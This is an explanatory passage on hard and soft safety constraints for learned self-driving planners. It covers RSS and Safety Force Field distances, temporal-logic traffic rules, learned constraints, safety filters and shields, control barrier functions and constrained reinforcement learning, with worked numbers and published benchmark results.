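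To decide when it is too late, the software calculates where the car could be at each future moment if it braked with any force between the safety procedure's minimum and the hardest braking possible. NVIDIA calls this region of space and time the car's claimed set. The software also calculates a claimed set for every other road user. If two claimed sets are about to overlap, each road user must do at least as much to reduce the overlap as its safety procedure would.

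When one car follows another, only the rear car has to act, because the front car would make the overlap worse by braking. If a car swerves in from the side, the car beside it may brake or steer away, but a car with vehicles on both sides has to brake and stay on course.

With the first set of numbers from the RSS example, the rear car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and the front car needs 25. Their claimed sets therefore touch at a gap of 25 metres (ignoring the time the brakes take to build up). RSS requires 40 metres because its formula includes half a second of response time and the rear car's acceleration during that time. NVIDIA leaves response time out of the basic rule and expects each developer to add a margin for its own system's delay. A developer who used the same worst case as RSS would also get 40 metres, so the two methods agree in this simple case.

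NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* describes an image in which each pixel stands for one combination of steering and acceleration. The pixel is green if the combination meets every constraint and red if it breaks any. The learned planner could then choose freely among the green combinations.

The Safety Force Field deals only with collisions. Nistér and colleagues put traffic lights, signs and right of way in a separate layer so that basic collision avoidance still works when the car misreads a sign. They acknowledge that a car could obey every constraint and still block everyone by stopping in a junction, which takes another rule to prevent.

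### Are worst-case distances too cautious?

Critics often object that distances like these don't suit dense traffic. Few drivers will leave a 40-metre gap empty at 72 km/h. Each time someone merges into it, the self-driving car has to drop back, which opens a new gap for the next driver. If every car were five metres long and kept the full distance, one lane would carry about 1,590 cars an hour at that speed, compared with about 2,670 with the 22-metre gap.

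Nistér and colleagues raise a more specific problem with merging in slow traffic. A driver often changes lanes by edging one corner of the car into the next lane before there is a full gap. The car is then too close to the vehicle behind it both lengthwise and sideways. A method that measures these distances separately, and requires at least one of them to be safe, forbids the manoeuvre. RSS works roughly this way, although NVIDIA doesn't name it. NVIDIA claims that the Safety Force Field permits the merge because it evaluates both directions together, but illustrates this with diagrams and doesn't report a comparison in real traffic.

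Mobileye replies that RSS already excludes the true worst case. If the car had to allow for a vehicle that could stop instantly, it would treat everything ahead as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree that traffic couldn't then flow normally. They also reject a rule that lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their speed, because in most societies such a car would hold up traffic.

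Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, made the same case with footage of a road in Jerusalem. The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) describes the scene, in which a lane joins a larger road and then disappears, just as other drivers try to cross in the opposite direction. A car that won't push in gets stuck, and the queue grows behind it.

The required distance also shrinks quickly as speed falls. At 5 metres per second (18 km/h), the first set of numbers gives a gap of under six metres, which is much less of a problem in a queue. The objection is stronger at higher speeds. A developer can shorten the gap there by assuming that the car has better brakes or that the vehicle ahead will brake more gently, but the car is then unprotected whenever those assumptions are wrong.

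### Writing a stop sign in temporal logic

A distance formula describes one moment. Many traffic rules depend on the order of events, such as stopping before entering a junction. Temporal logic is a notation for statements of this kind, built from words such as "always" and "until". A stop-sign rule could look like this:

G(n → (¬e W s))

The letters stand for facts that are true or false at each moment:

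- n: the front bumper has just come within 30 metres of the stop line.
- e: the front bumper is past the line.
- s: the car is stationary, with its bumper no more than two metres before the line.

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". W means "until", but the awaited event may never happen. In English, whenever the car comes within 30 metres of a stop line, it must not cross the line until it has stopped there.

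To check a trajectory, software determines whether n, e and s are true at each planned moment, then checks the order in which they become true. If a car rolls through at 9 km/h, e becomes true but s never does, so the trajectory fails the check.

Small changes to the formula can have serious effects. If n were true during the whole approach instead of only at its start, a car that stopped a metre before the line and set off again would still be in the approach. It would have to stop again before crossing, so it could never legally enter the junction. If s meant only that the car was stationary, a car could stop in a queue 25 metres back and then roll through the sign without breaking the rule.

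The stricter version of "until" used in many textbooks requires the awaited event to happen. A trajectory covers only a few seconds and might end while the car is still slowing down, so this version would reject a good plan. The checker also has to record that the car stopped, because once the car is pulling away, its new trajectory no longer contains the stop.

### Where legal words resist translation

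The stop-sign rule is one of the easier ones because the law requires an event that software can identify. The engineer still has to decide what speed counts as stationary, since sensors rarely report exactly zero. Words like "sufficient" and "reasonable" are much harder to translate into limits a computer can check.

*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) proposes using the sideways distance from RSS to define "sufficient time and space" in a draft European requirement for sideways manoeuvres. Two vehicles have enough space if they could both steer towards each other during their response times, then steer away, without touching. This is precise enough for a computer to check, but it is one possible meaning of "sufficient", and the draft requirement doesn't specify how sharply the vehicles might steer.

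RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, a legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the meaning of "reasonable" changes over time, partly through court decisions about past accidents. A formula's parameters stay the same until somebody updates them, even if that meaning has changed.

The IEEE presentation defines "reasonably foreseeable" as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A developer still has to decide how rare an event can be before the car may ignore it. The working group's review of research on pedestrians gives average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second at crossings, but also a maximum of 12.4 metres per second for someone running across a junction, which is about the top speed of a world-class sprinter. If the car had to allow for that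 speed every time it passed someone on the pavement, it would have to drive very slowly through any town.

Yielding is difficult for a different reason. Nistér and colleagues consider a car that turns into a road where it should give way to crossing traffic, then gets stuck behind a stopped vehicle. At first it is at fault for obstructing the drivers it should have yielded to. After a while it is just another car in a queue, and the drivers behind are responsible for slowing down. Nobody can name the exact second when the responsibility changes, so NVIDIA treats any yielding beyond what the collision limit requires as a "polite best effort".

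*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) organises these judgements by expressing RSS in deontic logic, which has symbols for what someone must do and may do. In this reading, RSS obliges a car to avoid aggressive driving and permits it to drive assertively. Software could then work out what follows from these duties and permissions. But logic can't determine the line between assertive and aggressive driving, because that depends on what a particular society accepts.

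These definitions also affect who is blamed for a crash. In RSS, a car that fails to make the proper response is responsible. The Register objected in 2018 that a manufacturer could tolerate many crashes as long as someone else was to blame under its own definition of "cause". A public standard would partly answer this objection if it also set the numerical values used in the definitions.

### Limits learned from human drivers

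Instead of choosing a number for "reasonable", developers can try to learn the limit from what people do. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, trained a model on drone recordings of traffic at an urban intersection. The model looks at two successive moments, s_t and s_(t+1), and gives the change between them a score φ of zero or more. The scores are linked to probability by

p(s_(t+1) | s_t) ∝ exp(−φ)

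where ∝ means "is proportional to". Training adjusts the model so that changes found in the recordings receive a high probability and therefore a low φ. The planner must then keep φ at or below 0.05. A change exactly at that threshold is still about 95 per cent as likely as one with a score of zero.

Geng and colleagues call this a soft constraint because it is meant to capture preferences such as comfort, but their planning problem includes it as a limit alongside written ones. The written limits include a maximum speed of 13.9 metres per second, a maximum acceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a minimum distance of 10 metres from the vehicle in front. That distance is the same at every speed, whereas the first set of RSS numbers would give a minimum of about 23 metres at DRIVE's maximum speed.

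The paper reports that the planner broke the learned limit in 0.00 per cent of time steps on recordings from a roundabout and a motorway, neither of which the model had seen in training, and in 0.08 per cent on a second recording from the intersection dataset. The planner broke the written distance limit far more often, in 4.70 per cent of steps at the roundabout, 4.58 per cent on the motorway and 3.31 per cent on the second intersection recording.

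A near-zero breach rate for φ means that the planner's driving was normal by the model's standard. It doesn't show that the driving was safe, and the distance results suggest that some of it wasn't. Geng and colleagues write that DRIVE had the lowest average breach rate of the methods they compared, but their table gives lower averages for two of the three alternatives on both intersection recordings.

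*Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues, 2024) combines human examples with written definitions of failure. Its network gives each candidate trajectory a value c between 0 and 1. During training, the target is 1 for the candidate closest to the human's path and 0 for candidates that collide, leave the road or stay stuck. A stationary candidate counts as stuck only if the car could safely have moved, so the network doesn't learn to give waiting at a red light a low value.

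The planner multiplies c by e^r, where r measures how closely the trajectory resembles human driving, and is more likely to select trajectories with a higher product. This makes the constraint soft, because a trajectory with a c of 0.01 is still more likely to be selected than one with a c of 1 if its r is higher by 5 (e⁵ is about 148).

Using all three kinds of failure reduced the share of closed-loop test scenarios with a collision from 29.6 to 24.6 per cent at intersections and from 36.9 to 27.1 per cent in traffic jams. The learned constraint helped, but the planner still collided in about a quarter of scenarios, so it needs a much stricter limit around it.

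Once training ends, DRIVE's learned limit is as fixed as a speed limit, in the sense that the model gives the same score to the same input and the threshold stays at 0.05. But nobody decided exactly what the limit forbids, and retraining on different recordings could change the result for a scene that nobody had reviewed. A limit learned this way can also permit drivers' bad habits, such as rolling stops.

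DRIVE's score is also much harder to inspect than the RSS following distance, because the network behind it has about 13,400 adjustable numbers, while the RSS distance has four parameters. A regulator can ask why a developer set b_min to 6 and then test the brakes on a wet road, but can't ask a similar question about one weight in the network.

A developer can get some of the benefits of both by writing the formula by hand and using recordings only to choose its parameters. For example, measurements of how hard people brake could supply b_max. The data then affects only that number, which an engineer can read, dispute and keep fixed until the next review.

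## Checking and correcting the learned plan on the road

A written limit does nothing until software applies it to a moving car. The safety filter does this from a position between the learned planner and the controls. At least once a second, it repeats a short sequence:

1. The learned planner proposes a trajectory, or a single command such as "accelerate at 1 metre per second squared".
2. The filter predicts where the proposal would take the car and tests the result against each hard constraint.
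3. If the proposal passes every test, the car executes it unchanged.
4. If the proposal fails any test, the car executes a corrected version or a fallback manoeuvre, an action that engineers prepared in advance, such as braking in lane.

The next round starts from fresh sensor data, so a fallback manoeuvre may last only a moment before the learned planner takes over again.

A complete planner is hard to write by hand, but Vitelli and colleagues argue that it is much easier to write a filter that only detects bad plans, such as ones that would hit something. Developers can also retrain the learned planner without rewriting the filter. Filters differ mainly in what they do when they reject a plan.

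### Switching to a simpler controller

The filter can discard the failed proposal and let a simpler controller take over. Control engineers call this the Simplex design. It combines a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers can analyse thoroughly, and a switch between them. In a car, the simple controller might only brake while keeping the car in its lane.

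The switch has to hand control to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the switch acts only when an obstacle is 30 metres away, the car will crash even if the simple controller works perfectly.

Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos tested a filter of this kind in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), although they didn't call it Simplex. They used reinforcement learning to train a motorway policy that chose one of seven actions every second: change lane to the left or right, speed up or slow down at 1 or 2 metres per second squared, or carry on as before.

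Whenever the self-driving car was faster than the car ahead, a rule required a minimum time gap of

ρ = 2(v_e − v_l) / d_max

where v_e is the self-driving car's speed, v_l is the speed of the car ahead and d_max is the hardest braking available. For a car travelling at 21 metres per second behind another at 16, with 5 metres per second squared of braking, the minimum is two seconds. If the gap was too short, the car ignored the policy and braked at d_max until it had slowed to the speed of the car ahead.

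Other rules prevented the car from changing lanes if the gap to the vehicle ahead in the new lane was too short, or if the vehicle behind in that lane was travelling faster. The researchers describe the rule about the vehicle behind as very conservative, but the self-driving car could not determine how hard that vehicle could brake.

This table gives results from 100 one-minute simulated scenarios for each combination of traffic and rules. Speeds are in metres per second.

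| Speed of slower traffic, other drivers | Collisions without rules | Collisions with rules | Average speed without rules | Average speed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, perfect | 2% | 0% | 20.71 | 20.62 |
| 18, imperfect | 3% | 0% | 20.09 | 20.08 |
| 16, perfect | 2% | 0% | 20.04 | 19.87 |
| 16, imperfect | 4% | 0% | 19.87 | 19.81 |

The rules eliminated the collisions and reduced average speed by less than 1 per cent. The car with rules also had no collisions in tests with position errors of up to 10 per cent, with lorries and motorcycles that were absent from its training, or in simulated rain. The comparison probably understates the value of rules, because even the version "without rules" had a rule that blocked lane changes that would cause an immediate collision.

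But the 400 scenarios with rules in the table cover only about 480 kilometres of driving, far too little to show that crashes would be rare on real roads. Like time to collision, the formula fails to detect tailgating. Makantasis and colleagues assume that vehicles on a motorway don't stop suddenly, whereas the RSS following distance is designed for sudden stops.

Switching straight to maximum braking is also needlessly rough when light braking would be enough. *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes a graded filter developed at Ford. It requires a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead, plus an allowance that grows with the closing speed. If the gap is too short and the car is closing, the filter chooses a response based on the time to collision. The car brakes at 4 metres per second squared if that time is below a low threshold,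 brakes at 2 if it is between that threshold and a higher one, and holds its speed if it is above both. The filter also keeps checking during a lane change, which takes about five seconds, and can abort it.

Nageshrao and colleagues kept retraining the policy on proposals that the filter had rejected. This reduced the filter's interventions, but never to zero. The researchers suggest that a trained network may always have some small chance of choosing an unsafe action, and that the rigidity of the rules may also be responsible.

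### Choosing among candidate plans

Braking in lane can be a poor substitute for a plan that was nearly right. SafetyNet, the system that Vitelli and colleagues built around a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving, chooses from a range of alternatives instead. When the network's trajectory fails a check, SafetyNet generates candidates that follow the lane. Some of them hold a speed, some hold a distance from the vehicle ahead, and others make an emergency stop. SafetyNet runs the same checks on each candidate and picks the acceptable one that is closest to the network's trajectory:

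chosen plan = the acceptable τᵢ with the smallest ‖τ − τᵢ‖

Here τ is the network's trajectory, τᵢ is a candidate, and the double bars denote the size of the difference between them. Suppose the network plans to drive at 12 metres per second behind a car travelling at 8. A candidate that follows the car at 8 is closer to the network's plan than an emergency stop, so the self-driving car slows to 8 and follows the car ahead.

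Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving that they had kept out of the training data. Other road users followed their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid a collision. The results are in events per 1,000 miles:

| Event | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
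| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The network alone drove very poorly, colliding about every 11 miles. The filter reduced collisions by 95 per cent, to about one every 217 miles. The count includes any approach to within 5 centimetres, so some of these events weren't actual contact. Passive driving, which meant falling behind the recorded driver's position while travelling much more slowly, increased by 29.5 per cent.

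The researchers also examined why the filter had intervened. The network often cut corners too closely, and it treated buses as if they were about the size of cars. It also sometimes failed to give way to oncoming vehicles near traffic lights, which the researchers traced to the artificial disturbances they had added to the training data to help the network recover from mistakes.

With the filter on, collisions stayed close to zero even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving. This makes early versions easier to test, but it also makes the whole system's collision rate a poor measure of how well the network drives.

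The team then tested SafetyNet for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. The network handled merging, yielding to pedestrians and edging around parked cars. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time. At the simulated collision rate, we would expect only about 0.7 collisions in 150 miles, so even a collision-free test of this length couldn't confirm that rate.

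In one simulated failure, a series of acceptable plans led to a bad position. SafetyNet did not limit how close the car could get to the lane boundary, and the network gradually brought the car near the dividing line. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the fallback trajectory could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it.

### Rules mined from driving logs

SafetyNet's engineers wrote its checks by hand. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) instead derive rules from recordings and use them as a shield, another name for a safety filter. They treated all the driving recorded in nuPlan, a collection of driving logs, as acceptable, and created bad examples by altering the recordings so that cars sped, tailgated or ran red lights.

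A language model then proposed rules in signal temporal logic, which can express requirements over time on measured quantities such as speed and distance. The software gave a rule a higher score if the original recordings satisfied it, and a lower score if the altered ones did or if the rule was complicated. It repeatedly changed the highest-scoring rules and scored the new versions. The final set required the car to stop at red lights, keep a minimum clearance and time to collision, and obey speed caps that depended on the lane.

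An engineer can read these rules, unlike the learned limit in DRIVE. However, the search can miss a kind of bad behaviour that the altered examples don't include. In a test on recordings of a robot driving among pedestrians, the researchers left out every altered example involving crowd density, and the resulting rules lost 96 per cent of the detection those examples had provided.

To enforce the rules, the shield calculates the margin by which a predicted movement satisfies or breaks them. This margin is called robustness. If a rule requires 2 metres of clearance, a car that leaves 3 metres has a robustness of 1, and a car that leaves 1.5 metres has a robustness of −0.5.

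The researchers tested the shield in Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL as the driver. About once a second, the model received an image from the front camera and chose to accelerate, coast, brake or make an emergency stop. The shield predicted the next five steps for each choice. If the model's choice broke a mined rule and a vehicle or pedestrian was close, the shield substituted the choice with the highest robustness.

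With the shield, collisions fell from 14 to 4 and red-light violations from 13 to 3, while completed routes fell from 32 to 30. The shield made 7,784 substitutions. One long stop could account for many of them, but the shield clearly did much more than intervene just before a few crashes.

The mined rules weren't completely hard constraints. If all four choices broke a rule, the shield still picked one of them. The shield also acted only when another road user was close, so it could apparently let the car run a red light at an empty junction.

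Other versions of the shield gave some weight to the driver's preference, so that a slightly safer action wouldn't always replace the one the driver had chosen. Across all six settings, including the strict one, collisions ranged from 4 to 9 and didn't rise or fall steadily as the weight increased, so differences of one or two collisions between settings mean little. Nukapotula and colleagues also acknowledge that any guarantee covers only the mined rules, so the shield doesn't protect against a danger those rules omit.

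### Adjusting a generative planner

Some learned planners create a trajectory by refining random noise. One of these generative planners, DiffusionDrive, starts near several typical trajectories and refines them in two steps. Sural and Rajkumar (2026) modified it in *DriveSafer* to reduce what they call catastrophic failures, in which the planned trajectory hits another road user, leaves the drivable area or goes in the wrong direction.

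DriveSafer adds training penalties for leaving the drivable area, getting too close to other road users and exceeding a jerk threshold. While driving, it creates several variants of the network's top-ranked trajectory by changing the heading or speed by 5 per cent or moving the trajectory sideways by less than a metre. It then checks these variants and the network's three top-ranked trajectories against the map and the predicted positions of other road users, and selects the safest.

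Small changes to the plan can be enough. A four-second plan may cover 100 metres at motorway speed, but a trajectory that clips the edge of the road might need to move by only a metre.

DriveSafer's limits are soft, because training only penalises breaches and the safest trajectory in a set may still be dangerous. Sural and Rajkumar write that the method rejects infeasible trajectories, but they don't describe a fallback manoeuvre for when every alternative is unacceptable. To make the selection step a hard limit, they would have to set a minimum standard and add a fallback for when no trajectory meets it.

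On 12,146 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, DriveSafer reduced catastrophic failures from 653 to 340, or from 5.4 to 2.8 per cent. Most of the improvement came from keeping trajectories on the road: failures that involved leaving the drivable area fell from 448 to 154. Other catastrophic failures fell only from 205 to 186. The map already shows where the road is, but avoiding a collision also requires predicting what other people will do.

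NAVSIM is also non-reactive, meaning other road users don't respond to the car. The result therefore measures the quality of short plans, and a car that executed one plan after another could do better or worse.

### Finding the closest permitted command

If a car brakes slightly too gently, the filter can find the closest command that satisfies every limit instead of replacing the whole plan. A control barrier function is one way to calculate that command.

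The function gives the car's remaining safety margin, usually written as h. A positive value means the car can still stop in time, and at zero it has to brake as hard as it can. The filter limits how quickly h may shrink, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero. A car with a large margin can therefore drive almost freely, and the filter starts to slow it down before an emergency stop becomes necessary.

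Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 25 metres away. It can brake at 6 metres per second squared and should stop at least 2 metres before the obstacle. For distance d, speed v, braking b and a required margin m,

h = d − v²/(2b) − m = 25 − 18.75 − 2 = 4.25 metres

The distance shrinks by v metres every second. If the car accelerates at a, its stopping distance also grows by v·a/b metres every second. The rate of change of h is therefore

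−v − v·a/b = −15 − 2.5a

Engineers might require h to shrink no faster than h per second, which here means 4.25 metres per second. This gives

−15 − 2.5a ≥ −4.25

and therefore a ≤ −4.3 metres per second squared.

If the learned planner proposes an acceleration of +1, the filter replaces it with −4.3, the closest permitted value. The filter leaves a proposed acceleration of −5 unchanged because it satisfies the limit.

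With this limit, h can shrink to about 1.56 metres after one second and 0.57 metres after two, but it never reaches zero. The filter requires harder braking, about 5.1 metres per second squared after the first second if the planner keeps commanding acceleration.

Engineers can make the filter act earlier or later by changing the permitted rate:

| Permitted shrinkage of h per second | Highest permitted acceleration at 25 metres | Distance at which the car can no longer hold 15 m/s |
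|---|---|---|
| Half of h | −5.15 m/s² | 50.75 m |
| h | −4.3 m/s² | 35.75 m |
| Twice h | −2.6 m/s² | 28.25 m |

The strictest setting makes the car slow down while it is still more than 50 metres from the obstacle, which might annoy passengers if the obstacle is about to move. The loosest setting lets the planner drive normally for longer but requires harder braking later.

The calculation also shows when a permitted command exists. At full braking, a is −6 and h stops shrinking, so full braking is always permitted as long as h isn't negative. But if an obstacle suddenly appears only 18 metres away, h is −2.75 and the formula requires braking of at least 7.1 metres per second squared. The car can't brake that hard, so no command satisfies the limit. The best it can do in its lane is brake fully, and it will still hit the obstacle at about 11 km/h.

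This example allows only braking and acceleration, so it could force a car to brake even when the planner was about to steer safely around the obstacle. A fuller version would include steering. Nageshrao and colleagues turned to control barrier functions because their earlier braking rules might cover only the situations the designers had considered.

Small corrections can be made with soft constraints instead of hard limits. *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a controller that adds up several penalties, including one for departing from the network's trajectory and one for getting close to obstacles. The obstacle penalty pushes the trajectory away from obstacles and is higher for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars.

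### A guard for an end-to-end driver

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of the closest permitted command to a network that turns camera, lidar and radar data into driving commands. Its filter is neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit rules. The filter uses the objects and planned path that the network already outputs, so the network doesn't need retraining.

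Each command is two numbers between −1 and 1. The first, u, ranges from full braking at −1 to full throttle at 1. The second controls steering. Four rules cap u in response to obstacles on the planned path, speeding, red lights and pedestrians. A fifth limits how sharply the car can steer at its current speed. If several rules limit the same number, the strictest applies.

For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line:

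v_stop = √(2·b·d)

Suppose the line is 20 metres away and the assumed braking is 4 metres per second squared. Then v_stop is about 12.65 metres per second, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second is about 2.35 too fast. The guard divides this excess by a scaling speed, say 5 metres per second, and sets the upper limit on u at about −0.47. A proposal of 0.3 (light throttle) becomes −0.47 (moderate braking), and the steering stays the same.

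The red-light limit also depends on the software's confidence that the light is red. When confidence is low, the guard restricts the command only partly. This avoids abrupt stops for misread lights, but it also weakens the limit when the light really is red.

The obstacle rule considers only objects within a corridor around the planned path, so the car doesn't brake for every vehicle parked at the kerb. The corridor narrows when the network plans to drive around an obstacle, so that the guard doesn't block the manoeuvre. Radar can trigger the rule even if the network doesn't recognise the object. In one test, the network treated a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it, but the guard detected something solid and intervened.

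The researchers tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other uses altered ones. Each system drove every route three times. The success rate is the percentage of routes completed cleanly, and the driving score combines progress with penalties for infractions.

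| Routes | Measure | Network alone | Network with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Familiar | Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Changed | Success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Changed | Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The guard helped most with fixed objects, which the network hit most often. Those collisions fell from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent of routes, while collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent and collisions with vehicles from 4.7 to 3.3 per cent. The reduction for vehicles is weak evidence because it amounts to about 10 collisions instead of 14 in 300 runs. The results for the network alone come from a public leaderboard rather than a new run by the same researchers, so some of the differences could come from the test set-up.

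The guard made the car slower. Infractions for driving below a minimum speed rose from 72.3 to 92.0 per cent, and more routes ran out of time. The driving score on the changed routes hardly moved because the extra delays cancelled out most of the benefit of fewer collisions.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues blame the driving score, which treats waiting and crashing as infractions that differ only in severity. They argue that benchmarks should put a cautious stop and a collision in separate categories. That seems right, but a car that is too slow on nine routes out of ten is still too timid, which is also a kind of extreme behaviour.

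Unnecessary interventions can also cause failures. On Bench2Drive, the guard reduced the network's route success rate from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent. A planner that rarely makes mistakes needs a more precise guard than one that often does, because the guard has few mistakes to correct and is more likely to interfere with a good plan.

### What intervening costs

A filter must allow for weak brakes, delays and bad predictions, so it will reject some plans that would have been safe. Developers can reduce these needless interventions by making the filter predict over a shorter time, but then it may act too late. Nukapotula and colleagues found this when they tested their shield on simulated indoor robots. An early version checked only the space directly in front of the robot at the next step, so it missed people who were about to cross from the side. These crossings caused 65 per cent of the remaining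 collisions. The researchers then made the shield check in every direction over five steps.

In their indoor tests, one of the robots' policies had a memory of its recent actions. If it chose to move forward and the shield made it stop, the memory still recorded a forward movement, and the policy's later decisions became less reliable. The strict shield reduced its success rate by 4.3 percentage points. When the researchers gave some weight to the policy's own preference, the loss fell to 1.1 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. With that change, collisions ended 18.5 per cent of attempts, down from 38.1 per cent without the shield. A driving network that remembers its earlier commands could have the same problem.

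Switching between the planner and the filter can also make the ride rough. Suppose the planner keeps commanding an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, and the filter overrides it with full braking at 6 metres per second squared. The car slows until the planner's command passes the filter, accelerates, and then has to brake again. If the command changes from +1 to −6 in a tenth of a second, the jerk is 70 metres per second cubed.

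Makantasis and colleagues avoid this rapid alternation by continuing to brake until the two cars' speeds match. A control barrier function can tighten its limit gradually instead. Filtering can also make driving smoother, as it did in SafetyNet, probably because that system also rejects trajectories with too much jerk. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues didn't measure ride comfort, so their results don't show whether the guard's corrections felt abrupt.

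The most serious problem arises when no acceptable action is left. In one Fail2Drive test, the network directed the car into the oncoming lane and the guard found no permitted command. The guard stopped the car, which avoided a collision, but it couldn't create a new route, so the car stayed stuck until time ran out.

Developers can reduce this risk by having the filter accept a plan only if the car could still stop safely after following it until the next check. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second will follow a new plan for half a second before the next check. It covers 7.5 metres in that time and then needs 18.75 metres to stop at 6 metres per second squared. The filter should accept the plan only if at least 26.25 metres ahead, plus any margin, will remain clear. If the next plan fails the check, the car can carry out the stop that the filter has already checked.

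The safety of the stored stop depends on how accurate the predictions behind it are. If another vehicle cuts in and brakes within those 26 metres, the stop may no longer be safe, and the filter has to find another manoeuvre or brake as hard as the car can.

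## Building the limits into training

Rejecting a bad proposal with a safety filter does not stop the learned planner from making it again. Developers can also apply limits during training, so that the planner learns to drive within them. The mildest way is to penalize collisions, as Waymo did when training ChauffeurNet. Stricter methods remove forbidden actions, cap the number of violations, move every output into a permitted range, or handle safety entirely outside the learned part.

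### Taking forbidden actions away

Suppose a planner's network gives a probability of 0.5 to moving into the left lane, 0.3 to staying in lane and 0.2 to braking. If a lorry is alongside on the left, a rule can set the first probability to zero. The software then scales up the other two so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.6 for staying in lane and 0.4 for braking. Engineers call this action masking.

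A mask blocks unsafe actions during training, so the simulated car doesn't have to crash thousands of times to learn to avoid them. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews earlier work on robots, cars and traffic signals and concludes that masking consistently speeds up learning. One system it describes removes unsafe lane changes before the policy chooses. If no safe action remains, the car falls back on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead.

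Steering and acceleration are harder to mask because they vary continuously. The same paper proposes two solutions. One makes a list of steering and throttle combinations and removes those the car can't physically carry out at its current speed and steering angle. The other lets the policy change the steering angle only by a limited amount. If the wheel is at 10 degrees and the largest permitted change is 5, the policy can choose anything from 5 to 15. Both methods remove only impossible commands, so a mask for safety also needs information about the surroundings.

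The drawback of masking is that the planner never experiences the forbidden actions. In the example, the car never moves into the lorry during training, so the network doesn't learn what would happen and may keep giving that action a high probability. The mask therefore has to stay on in the finished car. If the mask fails to register a lorry on the road, the network may not have learned to avoid moving into it.

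### Capping the number of violations

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety separate from the reward. The software receives a reward for good driving and a cost for each violation, and training looks for the driving policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the highest expected cost the designer will accept. The designer decides how many violations to tolerate instead of how many points to deduct for a crash.

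*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for cars, names the Lagrangian approach as the most common way to solve this problem. It turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ (lambda), which can't be negative:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ, which is raised if the cost is above d and lowered if it is below. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses two such weights to keep a racing car stable near the limits of its grip. One increases when the car rotates too quickly and the other when it slides sideways too much.

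An exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first has a reward of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second has a reward of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the first, although only the second is within the limit. With the Lagrangian formula, the first policy scores 90 − 4λ and the second scores 70 + 3λ, so the second scores higher when λ is above 20/7, or about 2.86.

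The limit doesn't affect which policy training chooses until λ gets that high. Suppose λ starts at zero and changes after each round by a tenth of the difference between the cost and the limit. Training then keeps the first policy for eight rounds, and the policy breaks the limit in each one. After that λ is 3.2 and training switches to the second policy. The second policy's cost is below the limit, so λ starts to fall, and two rounds later training returns to the first policy. A real network changes gradually instead of jumping between two policies, but its cost can also swing above and below the limit.

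*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that one Lagrangian method had an average violation rate of 90 per cent on one benchmark task and 47 per cent on another. The tasks used small simulated robots that the benchmark calls "Car", though they aren't road vehicles, and the paper presents these figures as a baseline for its own method to beat. Still, they are a good reason to keep this kind of training in simulation.

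### Why a capped average is not a hard constraint

Even if training succeeds completely and the policy stays within its limit, the car can still run red lights. If the cost is 1 for each red light the car runs, and d is 0.01 per kilometre, the car may run 10 in 1,000 kilometres, and a fleet that drives a million kilometres may run 10,000. The limit also doesn't control where the violations happen. They could be scattered at random or all come from one badly placed traffic light that the car misjudges every time.

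Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that limits on expected cost can allow rare but catastrophic failures on individual journeys. A hard constraint has to hold on every journey.

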